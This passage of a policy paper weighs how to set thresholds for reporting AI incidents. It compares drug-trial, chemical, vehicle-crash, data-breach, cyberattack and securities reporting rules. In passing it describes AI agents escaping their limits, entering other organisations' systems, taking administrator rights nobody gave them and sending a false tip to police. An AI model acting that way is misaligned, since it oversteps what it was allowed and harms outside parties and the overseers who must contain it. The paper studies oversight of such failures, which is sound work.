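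Jarow, Khozin and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, found that companies sent slightly more reports per drug application after the change than before. They then audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative. Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, adds that more than half of the 160 described reactions already listed in the drug's documentation. Only 38 met all three of the FDA's criteria, and 16 of those concerned events that the companies should have anticipated.

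With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 19%. At 14%, the office would receive about 2,400 informative reports a year along with 15,000 others. Jarow and colleagues warn that so many uninformative reports can make real dangers harder to detect. Their audit covers only the reports companies sent, so it can't show how many of the 2,400 would have been lost under a stricter rule.

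The officials blamed liability, unclear rules on when to report events as a group, and differences between countries' requirements. Those differences are some of the better evidence in favor of a shared definition of AI incidents, because a company that faces several definitions will tend to report anything that might meet any of them, and send it to everybody.

The FDA tried again with its final guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025). According to *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary by the professional body RQA, the guidance aims to reduce over-reporting by having companies analyse events together and look for a real change in risk. This is sensible, but the 2010 rule also asked companies to analyse events together. Jarow has complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.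 Better definitions can only partly reduce over-reporting as long as a company risks almost nothing by raising a false alarm and might be sued for staying silent.

A drug company can rarely tell from a single case whether a patient in a cancer trial fell ill because of the drug, the cancer or something else, but an AI developer with good logs can usually tell whether its model sent the messages in question. The developer is more often unsure whether the event was serious enough to report, and a legislature can reduce that doubt by writing clearer thresholds.

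### Plaintiffs and rivals

Lawsuits can lead a company to over-report or to stay silent. In drug trials, a company may over-report because it fears that a patient will sue it for hiding a danger. An AI developer may be more afraid of what its own report reveals because, as Hoefer warns, the details that help prevent the next failure can also help a plaintiff.

The most likely result is a report that is true but useless. If the company's engineers had seen the same fault two months earlier, its lawyers will want to leave that out, and SB 53's minimum requirements for a report would allow it. The state would still receive the report on time, and the inequality would not show that anything was wrong.

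Rivals can also use a candid company's record against it. If Alder reports 30 incidents and Birch reports 10, Birch's sales staff can tell customers that Alder's agents are less safe. But if Alder's agents worked for 10 million hours and Birch's for 1 million, Alder had three incidents per million hours and Birch had ten. A state that publishes each company's incident total should also publish the hours its agents worked, though companies would probably argue about how to count them.

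A company could also report its rival, since California accepts reports from members of the public, though there seems to be no public case of this yet. Such reports might be useful, because rivals have the expertise to notice failures and an incentive to report them. Officials would need to ask for evidence and let the accused company respond. Otherwise, companies would file many complaints timed to disrupt their rivals' product launches.

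Some critics suspect that large developers want stricter rules because they will hurt smaller competitors more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, a year before it asked California to extend the law, and that OpenAI says its new safeguards need "substantial engineering work" and meaningful amounts of computing power. The suspicion makes economic sense, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year would take 0.02% of a $50 billion turnover and 2% of a $500 million one.

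However, the charge fits incident reporting less well than it fits monitoring and security during training, which are expensive and make up most of what OpenAI asked for. Filing a report costs less, and a company too small to train a frontier model doesn't have to file one at all. A broad definition of an incident also hurts companies with many agents in use more than those with few. The greater risk is probably that incumbents will demand a definition that fits their own logging systems, rather than a broad one. Legislators can guard against this by asking smaller developers to test the wording on their own records before it becomes law.

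### Lower penalties for those who report

Economists usually propose punishing a company less if it reports itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) calculated the size of the reduction in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose a state fines developers $100 million whenever carelessness lets an agent break into somebody else's system, and has a 30% chance of catching each case. The expected fine is then $30 million per case. If the state lets developers that confess pay $30 million, or slightly less, they have no reason to hide the case, and carelessness still costs them about as much as before.

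The state also saves money, because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. If each investigation costs $1 million and the state investigates each of ten developers with 30% probability, it spends $3 million on average. If four of the ten have had a break-in and confess, only six remain, and the average cost falls to $1.8 million. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking $100 million.

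Lawsuits mean the state must reduce the fine further to get developers to report. Suppose a break-in leads to $20 million in damages once it becomes known. A developer that stays silent has a 30% chance of paying $120 million (the full $100 million fine plus damages), which averages $36 million. A developer that reports pays the $20 million in damages plus the reduced fine, so it will report only if that fine is no more than $16 million. If the state keeps the reduced fine at the original $30 million, developers won't report, even though that is far less than the full fine.

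Kaplow and Shavell assume in their basic model that people know whether they have done the harmful act. A developer that is unsure whether an event counts lacks that knowledge, and it may not want to pay $16 million to confess to something that was never an offence. The scheme is therefore better suited to clear violations than to forty ambiguous emails. It also depends on reducing a penalty for those who confess. SB 53's fine for incidents is for failing to report them, so a company that reports owes no such fine for California to reduce. That company mostly fears lawsuits, publicity and whatever else the report leads investigators to.

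GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, while Takáts proposes one to discourage banks from reporting everything. He would promise banks with a good reporting record that they won't face fines for some period. A safe harbour can protect a company from punishment for what it reports, or for an honest decision not to report. AI developers may need the first protection for incidents that clearly count and the second for doubtful ones.

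Any safe harbour carries the risk that a developer might be careless and then avoid penalties by filing a report. In the example above, complete immunity would reduce the expected fine for carelessness from $30 million to nothing. Limiting the protection to first reports of a given fault would help, because a company that reported the same escape five times would be protected only once. A pilot seems the right way to start, since nobody knows how much more developers would disclose if they had immunity.

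Takáts's other remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report, so that they consider how much of officials' attention it takes up. This would work poorly for AI incidents. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the fee would have to be $40 million to stop the company from reporting events with less than a 10% chance of counting. Reducing the fine to $167 million would have the same effect without a fee. Where officials receive too few reports, any fee would make things worse.

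States can also raise the chance of detecting an unreported incident. Doubling that chance has the same effect on the company's decision as doubling the fine, without requiring a penalty that might bankrupt the company. The US has had a whistleblower programme for bank reporting since 2021, which offers financial rewards and protection. FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in fiscal 2025.

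### Confidential reports

Aviation offers the best-known alternative to punishment. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, controllers and others report to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually waives the penalty, unless a crime or an accident was involved. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA itself maintains for different groups of workers.

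Companies and officials can learn a lot when nobody expects to be blamed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Few people blame a pilot for hitting a bird. An AI agent's escape is more embarrassing, so developers would probably report a smaller share of escapes, even with good protection.

Hiding names is also harder in AI than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone who follows the news could guess whose model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A confidential channel might work better for individual engineers than for companies. An engineer could tell a neutral body about a fault without identifying a colleague or waiting for the legal department, and the body could warn other developers about it without naming the source.

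Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, says that New York's reports on frontier AI will be confidential and proposes that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would then see each report, but a company that doesn't trust all of them may write a blander one.

If a state keeps a report out of public records, a journalist can't get it from the state, but a plaintiff may still be able to demand the company's own copy in a lawsuit. The 2022 federal statute on cyberattacks also keeps out of court both the report and any documents written solely to prepare it. A plaintiff can still get the underlying facts by obtaining the logs and questioning the engineers. This is a good compromise for AI incidents, because victims lose a convenient summary but keep the evidence they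 would have had if nobody had written a report.

If incident reports are confidential, the public has little to judge companies by. A state could therefore publish the number and severity of incidents at each company but keep the reported causes confidential. Companies would still suffer some embarrassment, but they could explain what went wrong without giving that explanation to everyone who wants to sue them.

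### Different reports for different events

A state can reduce the volume problem by asking for less about minor events. Companies would promptly send a full report on each serious incident and periodically send a list of the minor ones, with a line on each. In the example of the office that can read 100 reports, suppose companies classify 90 of their 1,000 events as serious, and these include 50 of the 60 important ones. The staff can read all 90 and find those 50, more than they found under the narrow rule or with the quick sort.

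The weakness is that companies grade their own incidents. A developer that would once have withheld an awkward incident can now report it as minor, alongside failed file transfers and misdirected calendar invitations. This is another form of relabelling, and it is harder to punish because the company did report the incident.

Officials can discourage companies from misgrading serious events as minor by picking a few events listed as minor at random and asking for the logs. Suppose a company has listed 100 events as minor and ten of them were serious. If officials check ten of the 100, they have about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the misgraded events. That is more than double the assumed 30% chance of discovering an event the company didn't report, and the checks take very little staff time. A company caught misgrading could lose its safe harbour for a year and have to send full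 reports on every event until it earned back the right to use the shorter form.

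## Four disputed reporting thresholds in other industries

A legislature that fixes a threshold for AI incidents has to guess how many reports the threshold will produce and how honestly companies will assess their own failures, as authorities in other industries already have. In the United States, officials and companies have argued over which chemical accidents, automated-vehicle crashes and cyberattacks companies should report, and in the EU they have argued over personal data breaches. Companies have been reporting under three of these disputed rules for years, but the cyberattack rule has not yet taken effect.

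### Chemical accidents

In 1990 Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates why chemical accidents happen but can't fine anyone. Congress also told it to write a reporting rule. The CSB began work in 1998 and had no such rule for two decades, relying instead on news stories and on alerts to other agencies. It asked for public comments on a possible rule in 2009 but then dropped the effort. Environmental groups sued, and in February 2019 a federal judge gave the CSB a year to issue the rule.

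Drafting can't have caused the long delay, because once the Board had to act, it published its final rule two months after its proposal, according to Gawda Media's *Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Rule on Release Reporting*. The Board forecast 200 reportable releases a year, but its running totals suggest that companies have reported about 100 a year since the rule took effect on 23 March 2020. Either the forecast was too high or companies are failing to report. The public database can't show which, because, by the Board's description, it contains only the releases that companies reported.

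The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) rule covers any accidental release of a hazardous substance that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Crowell & Moring's *CSB’s New Accidental Release Reporting Requirement* quotes the definition of a serious injury as "any injury or illness that results in death or inpatient hospitalization" and gives the reporting deadline as eight hours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR Part 1604* (2024), property damage is substantial if it is estimated at $1 million or more, whether at the plant or outside it.

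Suppose a valve fails at a water-treatment works and a worker breathes in chlorine. The works must report the accident to the CSB if doctors admit her to hospital, but not if they treat her for six hours and send her home. Whether the company must report therefore depends on a decision by a doctor who doesn't work for it and probably doesn't know the rule.

The Board had first proposed a lower threshold. Its draft counted injuries that needed more than first aid or kept somebody off work for a day, and it gave companies four hours to report. After companies objected, the Board raised the threshold to hospital admission, which employers already had to report to the federal workplace-safety regulator, and extended the deadline to eight hours.

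The federal rule on accidental chemical releases defines a release broadly. Exponent's *How Will the New Federal Law for Accidental Releases Reporting Affect You* (2021) explains that earlier federal laws required a report when a plant released more than a set quantity of a chemical, while this rule depends on the effects. It has no minimum quantity and covers any substance that may cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, even if the substance is on no official list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR Part 1604* (2021) also counts the air inside a plant as ambient air. Without that clause, a company could argue that a fatal leak in a closed workshop was not a release because it never reached the outside air. Some AI developers would like to make a similar argument about an agent that stays on their own servers.

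The older duty, based on quantity, still exists. A plant that lets more than ten pounds of chlorine escape has to call the National Response Center, a federal hotline, even if nobody is hurt. American chemical law therefore requires one report when a company fails to contain something dangerous and another when somebody gets hurt. California's SB 53 mostly requires only the second kind of report. The two chemical duties are also fairly easy to meet together, because a company that has reported to the hotline can satisfy the CSB by sending it the report's identification number within 30 minutes.

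Companies had a year's grace before enforcement began. The Environmental Protection Agency can now penalise a company that misses the eight-hour deadline, so the CSB does not have to punish the people it needs to interview. The CSB does not seem to have revised its thresholds. The 2024 code has the same $1 million figure that Crowell & Moring described when the rule was new, although inflation has made it slightly easier to reach each year.

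### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, ordered named companies to report crashes. It did so without a new statute, relying on what NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) calls its "broad information gathering authority". It has amended the order three times.

The order separates automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. For automated driving, companies originally had to report any crash that caused injury or property damage, even a scratched bumper, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). For driver assistance, they had to report only more serious crashes, such as those that killed someone,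 sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow.

A crash counts under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. If the order covered only crashes in which the system was on at the moment of impact, a car that returned control to its driver one second before hitting a wall would produce no report.

| Version | Threshold for automated driving | Threshold for driver assistance | Other changes |
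|---|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2021 | Any injury or property damage | Serious crashes, including any that needed a tow | |
| First amendment, August 2021 | Unchanged | Unchanged | New online form |
| Second amendment, May 2023 | Minor damage still counted | Serious crashes | |
| Third amendment, June 2025 | Minor damage excluded in some crashes | A tow alone no longer enough | Five days instead of one for the worst crashes; fewer duplicate reports; no monthly report from companies without crashes |

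NHTSA used to require reports of automated driving crashes with any property damage, but it relaxed the rule to cover only property damage above $1,000. The agency describes the change as adding a property damage threshold for less severe crashes, while FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists reporting crashes above $1,000 as a new requirement.

The threshold is better designed than a flat $1,000 cutoff because it also depends on how the crash happened. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* shows that a company must still report a crash that does less than $1,000 of damage if its vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. The rule exempts crashes in which somebody else runs into the automated car, does less than $1,000 of damage and causes nothing worse. The automated car is probably not at fault in most of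 the exempt crashes.

If a robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow and the driver behind taps its bumper at walking pace, the company has nothing to report, because the other car did the striking and the dent costs $700. Yet a regulator would want to know that the robotaxi brakes for shadows before it does so at 70 miles an hour. Any rule that uses apparent blame to screen out reports will exclude some cases like this.

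Reuters reported in December 2024 that a team advising President-elect Trump had recommended scrapping the order, that Tesla disliked it, and that the main trade group for the other carmakers considered it burdensome. Tesla complained that NHTSA published the figures in a way that misled people about Tesla's cars. NHTSA kept the order but eased it. Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), but objected that the new version dropped some crashes and did little about companies that underreport.

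Tesla had a point about the figures. NHTSA's first release of data, in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, while some rivals had to wait for a customer or the police to tell them about a crash. A company that learns of fewer of its crashes looks safer in the totals. NHTSA warns on its data page that differences in companies' access to crash data can affect what they report, and that it hasn't adjusted the totals for the number of vehicles or miles driven.

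The same release listed 130 crashes of automated driving systems, of which 108 injured nobody. An injury threshold would have excluded about five-sixths of NHTSA's early evidence on robotaxis. Much of it was trivial, but the agency had to collect it to find that out.

The effect of the 2025 changes on the count is difficult to measure. Suppose automated cars have 100 crashes in a month, and in 30 of these the manufacturer and the operator both file a report, so NHTSA receives 130. If the duplicates disappear and 15 minor crashes no longer qualify, it receives 85. Reports have fallen by about 35%, although the number of crashes has not changed. Meanwhile, the growing number of robotaxis pushes the count up. NHTSA keeps the data from earlier versions of the order in a separate archive, which should prevent anyone from joining the two series by accident. Analysts could apply the new threshold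 to the old crashes, as the FAA did with runway incursions, but only where the old reports give the cost of the damage.

NHTSA ended the monthly reports from companies without crashes, and with them a way to notice when a company had stopped reporting. If a company that used to file every month stopped, an official could call and ask why. Now a missing report may mean that there were no crashes, or that the person who used to send the reports has left. NHTSA presents the change as a way to streamline reporting, and the monthly form may have been a nuisance for a company with a dozen test cars. But a frontier AI developer would need negligible effort to add a signed line to a quarterly summary confirming that it had no incidents to report.

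A company can also report an incident as required and still leave out the most important facts. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash promptly but left out the dragging. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Officials could check Cruise's report against video and the accounts of the injured woman and other witnesses, but they would have no such evidence if an AI developer left the worst detail out of a report about an incident on its own servers.

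### Personal-data breaches in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, sets reporting duties for personal data breaches according to the risk they pose. A company must keep its own record of every breach. It must notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high.

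Companies in the EU and a few neighbouring countries reported an average of about 360 data breaches a day in the year to January 2025, and more than 440 a day in the following year, according to annual surveys by the law firm DLA Piper. Many of these reports concern routine mistakes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that about half of the breaches reported to it in 2024 involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

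The differences between countries are more surprising. In the year to January 2025, DLA Piper counted about 33,000 notifications in the Netherlands and 28,000 in Germany, which has nearly five times as many people. France's authority received about 5,600 in 2024. That is roughly 185 notifications per 100,000 inhabitants in the Netherlands, 33 in Germany and 8 in France.

All three countries apply the same regulation, with the same threshold and the same 72-hour deadline, but their counts are nearly useless for comparing one country with another. Carelessness surely doesn't explain all of the 20-fold difference in reporting between Dutch and French companies. Dutch companies had more practice, because the Netherlands had its own notification law two years before the GDPR applied, and lawyers in different countries may disagree about which misdirected letters are harmless.

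In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the GDPR's threshold for reporting data breaches as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. As McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains, companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was serious enough that they must also tell the people affected, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

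This would raise the threshold in two ways. The risk would have to be high, whereas any real risk is enough now. It would also have to be likely, whereas companies must now report unless risk is unlikely. Suppose a laptop containing the home addresses of 300 customers disappears from a train, and the company can't tell whether a thief took it or a cleaner threw it away. Today the company must report the loss because it can't show that harm is unlikely. Under the proposal, it could reasonably decide not to report it. The change from "report unless" to "report if" may matter more than the word "high", since companies are often unsure what happened to lost data.

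Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) records that the two EU bodies responsible for data protection supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026. An authority would normally want to keep receiving information, so their support is fairly good evidence that many of the reports are not worth reading. It isn't conclusive, because an overworked office would also benefit from receiving fewer reports.

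National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, kept the higher threshold and tried to make it clearer. Under the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, would publish one list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to create a high risk and another of circumstances in which it isn't. It would have to review both lists at least every three years. Companies would still have to assess and record each breach, so an inspector could later ask to see the ones they had chosen not to report.

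The lists could reduce the differences between countries if they include enough ordinary cases, such as the misdirected payslip and the lost laptop. But they would be due up to nine months after the new rules began to apply, and under the draft, their absence wouldn't excuse a company from reporting. Until then, companies in 27 countries would have to interpret "high risk" without them.

None of this is law yet. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that work in the Parliament had paused because its largest group was divided. Until the institutions agree, the 72-hour deadline and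 the lower threshold remain in force.

### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

CIRCIA, the 2022 statute on cyberattacks, grew out of the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In 2021 criminals encrypted computers at Colonial, which shut down its pipeline, and the public noticed because petrol stations on the East Coast ran short of fuel. The SolarWinds attackers hid their code in an update to widely used software and spied on government agencies and companies for months without disrupting anything. The public learned of the spying only because a security company, FireEye, found that the attackers had stolen from it and announced the theft.

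A rule based on disruption would cover the attack on Colonial but not the one on SolarWinds' customers. Congress wanted both kinds reported, but it required reports only of "substantial" incidents and left CISA to define the word. The deadlines are 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment.

CISA's proposal of April 2024 counted an incident as substantial if it had any one of four effects:

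- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

Industry groups and members of Congress from both parties complained that the rule went further than Congress intended. Much of their criticism concerned how many organisations it would cover, but they also disputed which effects should make an incident reportable. The item on disruption doesn't include the word "substantial" or "serious", so a company might fear having to report a one-hour outage of a warehouse system. CISA tried to reassure companies with examples of incidents that would normally not count, such as a brief outage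 of a public website that provides no critical service.

The item on suppliers has no minimum severity. An intruder who got into a hospital's network through its payroll provider, looked around and left would trigger a report. Critics could point out that the statute's clause on suppliers mentions loss of service, and argue that access alone isn't enough. On that reading, the rule would miss another attack like SolarWinds, which consisted entirely of access. The argument over whether an AI agent's escape should count before it hurts anyone is very similar. The supplier item is also the part of the proposal that best fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although the statute covers only critical infrastructure.

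Companies also complained about overlapping requirements, and this complaint is easier to sympathise with. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents already in effect, run by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how electricity, gas, oil and water companies said at meetings in 2026 that a single attack on a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

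Congress had given CISA until October 2025 to finish the rule. The agency missed that date, and a shutdown of its parent department disrupted its meetings with companies in 2026. In July it expected to finish by September. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the rule's scope was still open. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, treats the review as companies' last chance to press for changes. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still under review on 10 November.

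More than four and a half years after Congress passed the statute, no company has had to file a report under it, and nobody knows whether the feared flood of reports would have come. If CISA's eleven-year forecast of about 210,000 reports was as inaccurate as the CSB's forecast, the true number might be 100,000 or 400,000. Meanwhile, CISA has been improving its voluntary form and now asks for detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. That should make the reports it receives more useful, but companies can still choose not to send one.

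### How far the lessons carry over to AI

| | Who disagreed | What the authority fixed | What happened to reports | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical accidents | Environmental groups against the CSB over the delay; companies over injuries and timing | Death, hospital admission or $1 million in damage | About half the forecast | Apparently not |
| Automated vehicles | Carmakers against safety groups | At first, any injury or damage for automated driving | Mostly crashes without injuries; totals depend on who can see their crashes | Yes, raised in 2025 |
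| EU data breaches | Mainly over simplification against privacy | Any breach, unless risk is unlikely | Over 100,000 a year, very uneven between countries | Higher threshold proposed, not yet law |
| US cyberattacks | Companies and members of Congress against CISA | Only the deadlines, so far | No reports under CIRCIA yet | Not yet final |

The thresholds in these industries work best when the reporting company doesn't decide whether an incident has crossed them. For example, a report may be required when a doctor admits a patient, a sensor fires an airbag or a tow truck takes a car away. An official can check afterwards whether these events happened, and a company gains little by arguing about what "serious" means. The federal definition of an AI control incident uses the word "significant" without tying it to events of this kind. A legislature could do so by requiring a report whenever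 an agent logs in to a system that belongs to somebody else, obtains administrator rights nobody gave it, or does something that makes an outside organisation replace its passwords. Such a list would miss some bad events and include some trivial ones, as hospital admission does, but a developer's engineers could apply it without asking a lawyer.

The risk of discovery by outsiders does much less to enforce reporting when a failure stays inside the developer. When a chemical plant poisons a worker, an ambulance comes, and a crashed car blocks the road. Even a data thief often reveals the theft by trying to sell the data. Companies in these industries therefore report knowing that they may be found out anyway. An AI agent that escapes its limits but never leaves its developer's servers is more like a leak inside a sealed plant whose workers all signed confidentiality agreements. A threshold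 copied from the chemical rule would have the same wording but much weaker enforcement. The older American duty to report chemical releases above a set quantity is a better model for AI because it applies before anyone is hurt, though someone still has to measure the release.

AI also has far fewer reporting organisations. Europe receives so many breach notifications because a huge number of organisations submit them, many with no security staff. The American state AI laws cover perhaps half a dozen companies with excellent engineers, few enough for an official to phone in a morning. If a threshold produces too many trivial reports, the office can find out why within weeks and issue examples, without waiting for the three-year reviews that the EU envisages. The volume could still be large, since one developer may run millions of agents, but the reports would come from a few companies that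 could sort and summarise them in the same way.

Small numbers, however, make the results harder to interpret. If breaches were independent, luck alone would rarely change the Dutch total of 33,000 by much more than 1% from one year to the next, so it would not explain a 10% rise. Suppose frontier developers average five serious incidents a year. Luck alone would produce two or fewer in about one year in eight, and eight or more about as often. A governor could raise the threshold, see reports fall from eight to two, and claim success when the fall was pure chance. For several years, officials will learn more from reading each report than from counting them.

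The lack of historical records for AI agents adds to this problem. The CSB had decades of chemical accidents to look back on when it forecast how many reports it would receive, and it was still wrong by a factor of about two. If all the frontier developers together went a year without an incident that injured anyone, the true average could still be as high as three a year, because an average of three produces a year with none about 5% of the time. A threshold based on injury would therefore take many years to show how dangerous the models are, and the models would have changed by then. A threshold based on escapes would show it sooner because escapes are more common.

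Among these four cases, no authority began with a narrow rule and widened it later. NHTSA first required reports of almost every crash and dropped the least useful ones after four years of data, and the EU is trying to do the same. The CSB began with a narrow rule and has kept it narrow. This counts somewhat against starting narrow, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend for AI. Officials have more information when they cut a broad rule than when they widen a narrow one, because they can see which reports were worthless but not which events went unreported.

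The evidence is thin, though. Four disputed thresholds are not a fair sample of reporting rules, and the FAA did widen its definition of a runway incursion. Both moves towards higher thresholds came in 2025, when the US and the EU were cutting regulation generally, so they may reflect politics more than what officials learned from the reports. CISA's experience also shows the risk of proposing a broad rule. Its proposal drew so much opposition that the US still has no mandatory reports under CIRCIA, whereas with a narrower rule CISA might have been collecting them for a year.

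## Who should fix the definition, how precisely, and how it is revised

CISA has spent more than four years working out which cyberattacks count as "substantial" under the 2022 statute. Congress could instead have written numerical thresholds into the law, or let companies and courts interpret the word case by case. A legislature that wants reports of AI incidents has the same choices. It must also decide who can change the definition when AI agents start failing in unforeseen ways.

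### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which are precise, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, which are open, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anybody acts, whereas a court settles the details of a standard only afterwards, for example by deciding whether 60 was reasonable on a wet road. Rules therefore usually take more effort to write than standards but less to apply, both for the people who must obey them and for the courts.

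A precise definition is worth its cost when people have to apply the law often to similar events. Suppose a precise definition of an AI incident costs $3 million more to write than a vague one, because officials have to study past failures and consult widely. Deciding whether an odd event counts then costs $2,000 under the precise definition and $30,000 under the vague one, which needs a legal opinion each time. The precise definition saves $28,000 per event, so it recovers its extra cost after about 107 events. That would take about 21 years if developers had to classify five events a year, and about six weeks if they had to classify 1,000.

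The larger number is probably closer to the truth, because a developer has to consider many odd events to find the few it must report. But the events also have to stay similar. If agents change so quickly that the state must rewrite its definition every two years, each version has only two years to make up for the effort of writing it, which requires about 54 events a year.

Kaplow distinguishes precision from complexity. California's threshold of more than 50 casualties is precise and very simple, so it is quick to apply but misclassifies a great many events. A formula that combined the number of victims, the number of systems and the length of the incident would be just as precise and would probably misclassify fewer events, but engineers would need longer to apply it.

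Standards have another weakness in reporting law because courts clarify them by deciding cases, and a company that privately concludes its incident was not "significant" creates no case to decide. Each company could continue to rely on its own lawyers' interpretation of the word.

### A standard, a set of figures and a list

American securities law relies on a standard. Since December 2023, public companies have had to disclose material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing for investors. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must file within four business days, but Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that this period starts when the company itself decides the incident is material.

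Companies soon began using the form for incidents that were not material or that they had not finished assessing. In May 2024 a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked them to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to report the rest under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. He wanted to stop investors from mistaking minor incidents for serious ones without discouraging voluntary disclosure.

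The companies' caution was understandable. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* calls materiality unsettled in cybersecurity and describes SEC enforcement as close to a presumption that companies should disclose. The official's request seems to have worked, since Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found companies increasingly using Item 8.01 for minor incidents. Compliance Hub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 80 cyber filings by 54 companies up to early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05. Putting doubtful incidents under a separate heading added very little work and made filings under the mandatory heading informative again.

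The rule's future is uncertain. According to an article on LexBlog, the two Republican commissioners opposed it in 2023, and Republican appointees have since become the majority. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly. Companies were still using the item that summer. River Financial Corp filed under it on 25 June and amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the form.

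SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) welcomes a return to a "principles-based disclosure framework" in which companies apply longstanding materiality standards. These companies prefer vague law, while the Frontier Model Forum wants precise criteria for AI incidents. Businesses can reasonably prefer either, because a vague duty gives them more discretion and a precise one reduces the risk that a regulator will disagree with their judgment.

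Materiality would be a poor test for AI incidents because it protects investors, not the people an agent harms. The same loss is also less likely to count as material as a company grows. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A $100 million loss would be 0.005% of $2 trillion. Investors might still care about a humiliating hack, but a company could argue in good faith that they wouldn't.

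The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, sets numerical thresholds for reporting. Besides the thresholds for clients, hours and losses described earlier, Gomez and colleagues list two more: one for incidents that affect over 10% of a firm's users, and one for those that affect at least two member states. An AI version might count the outside organisations whose systems an agent entered and the hours before anybody stopped it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so it would exceed a 24-hour threshold.

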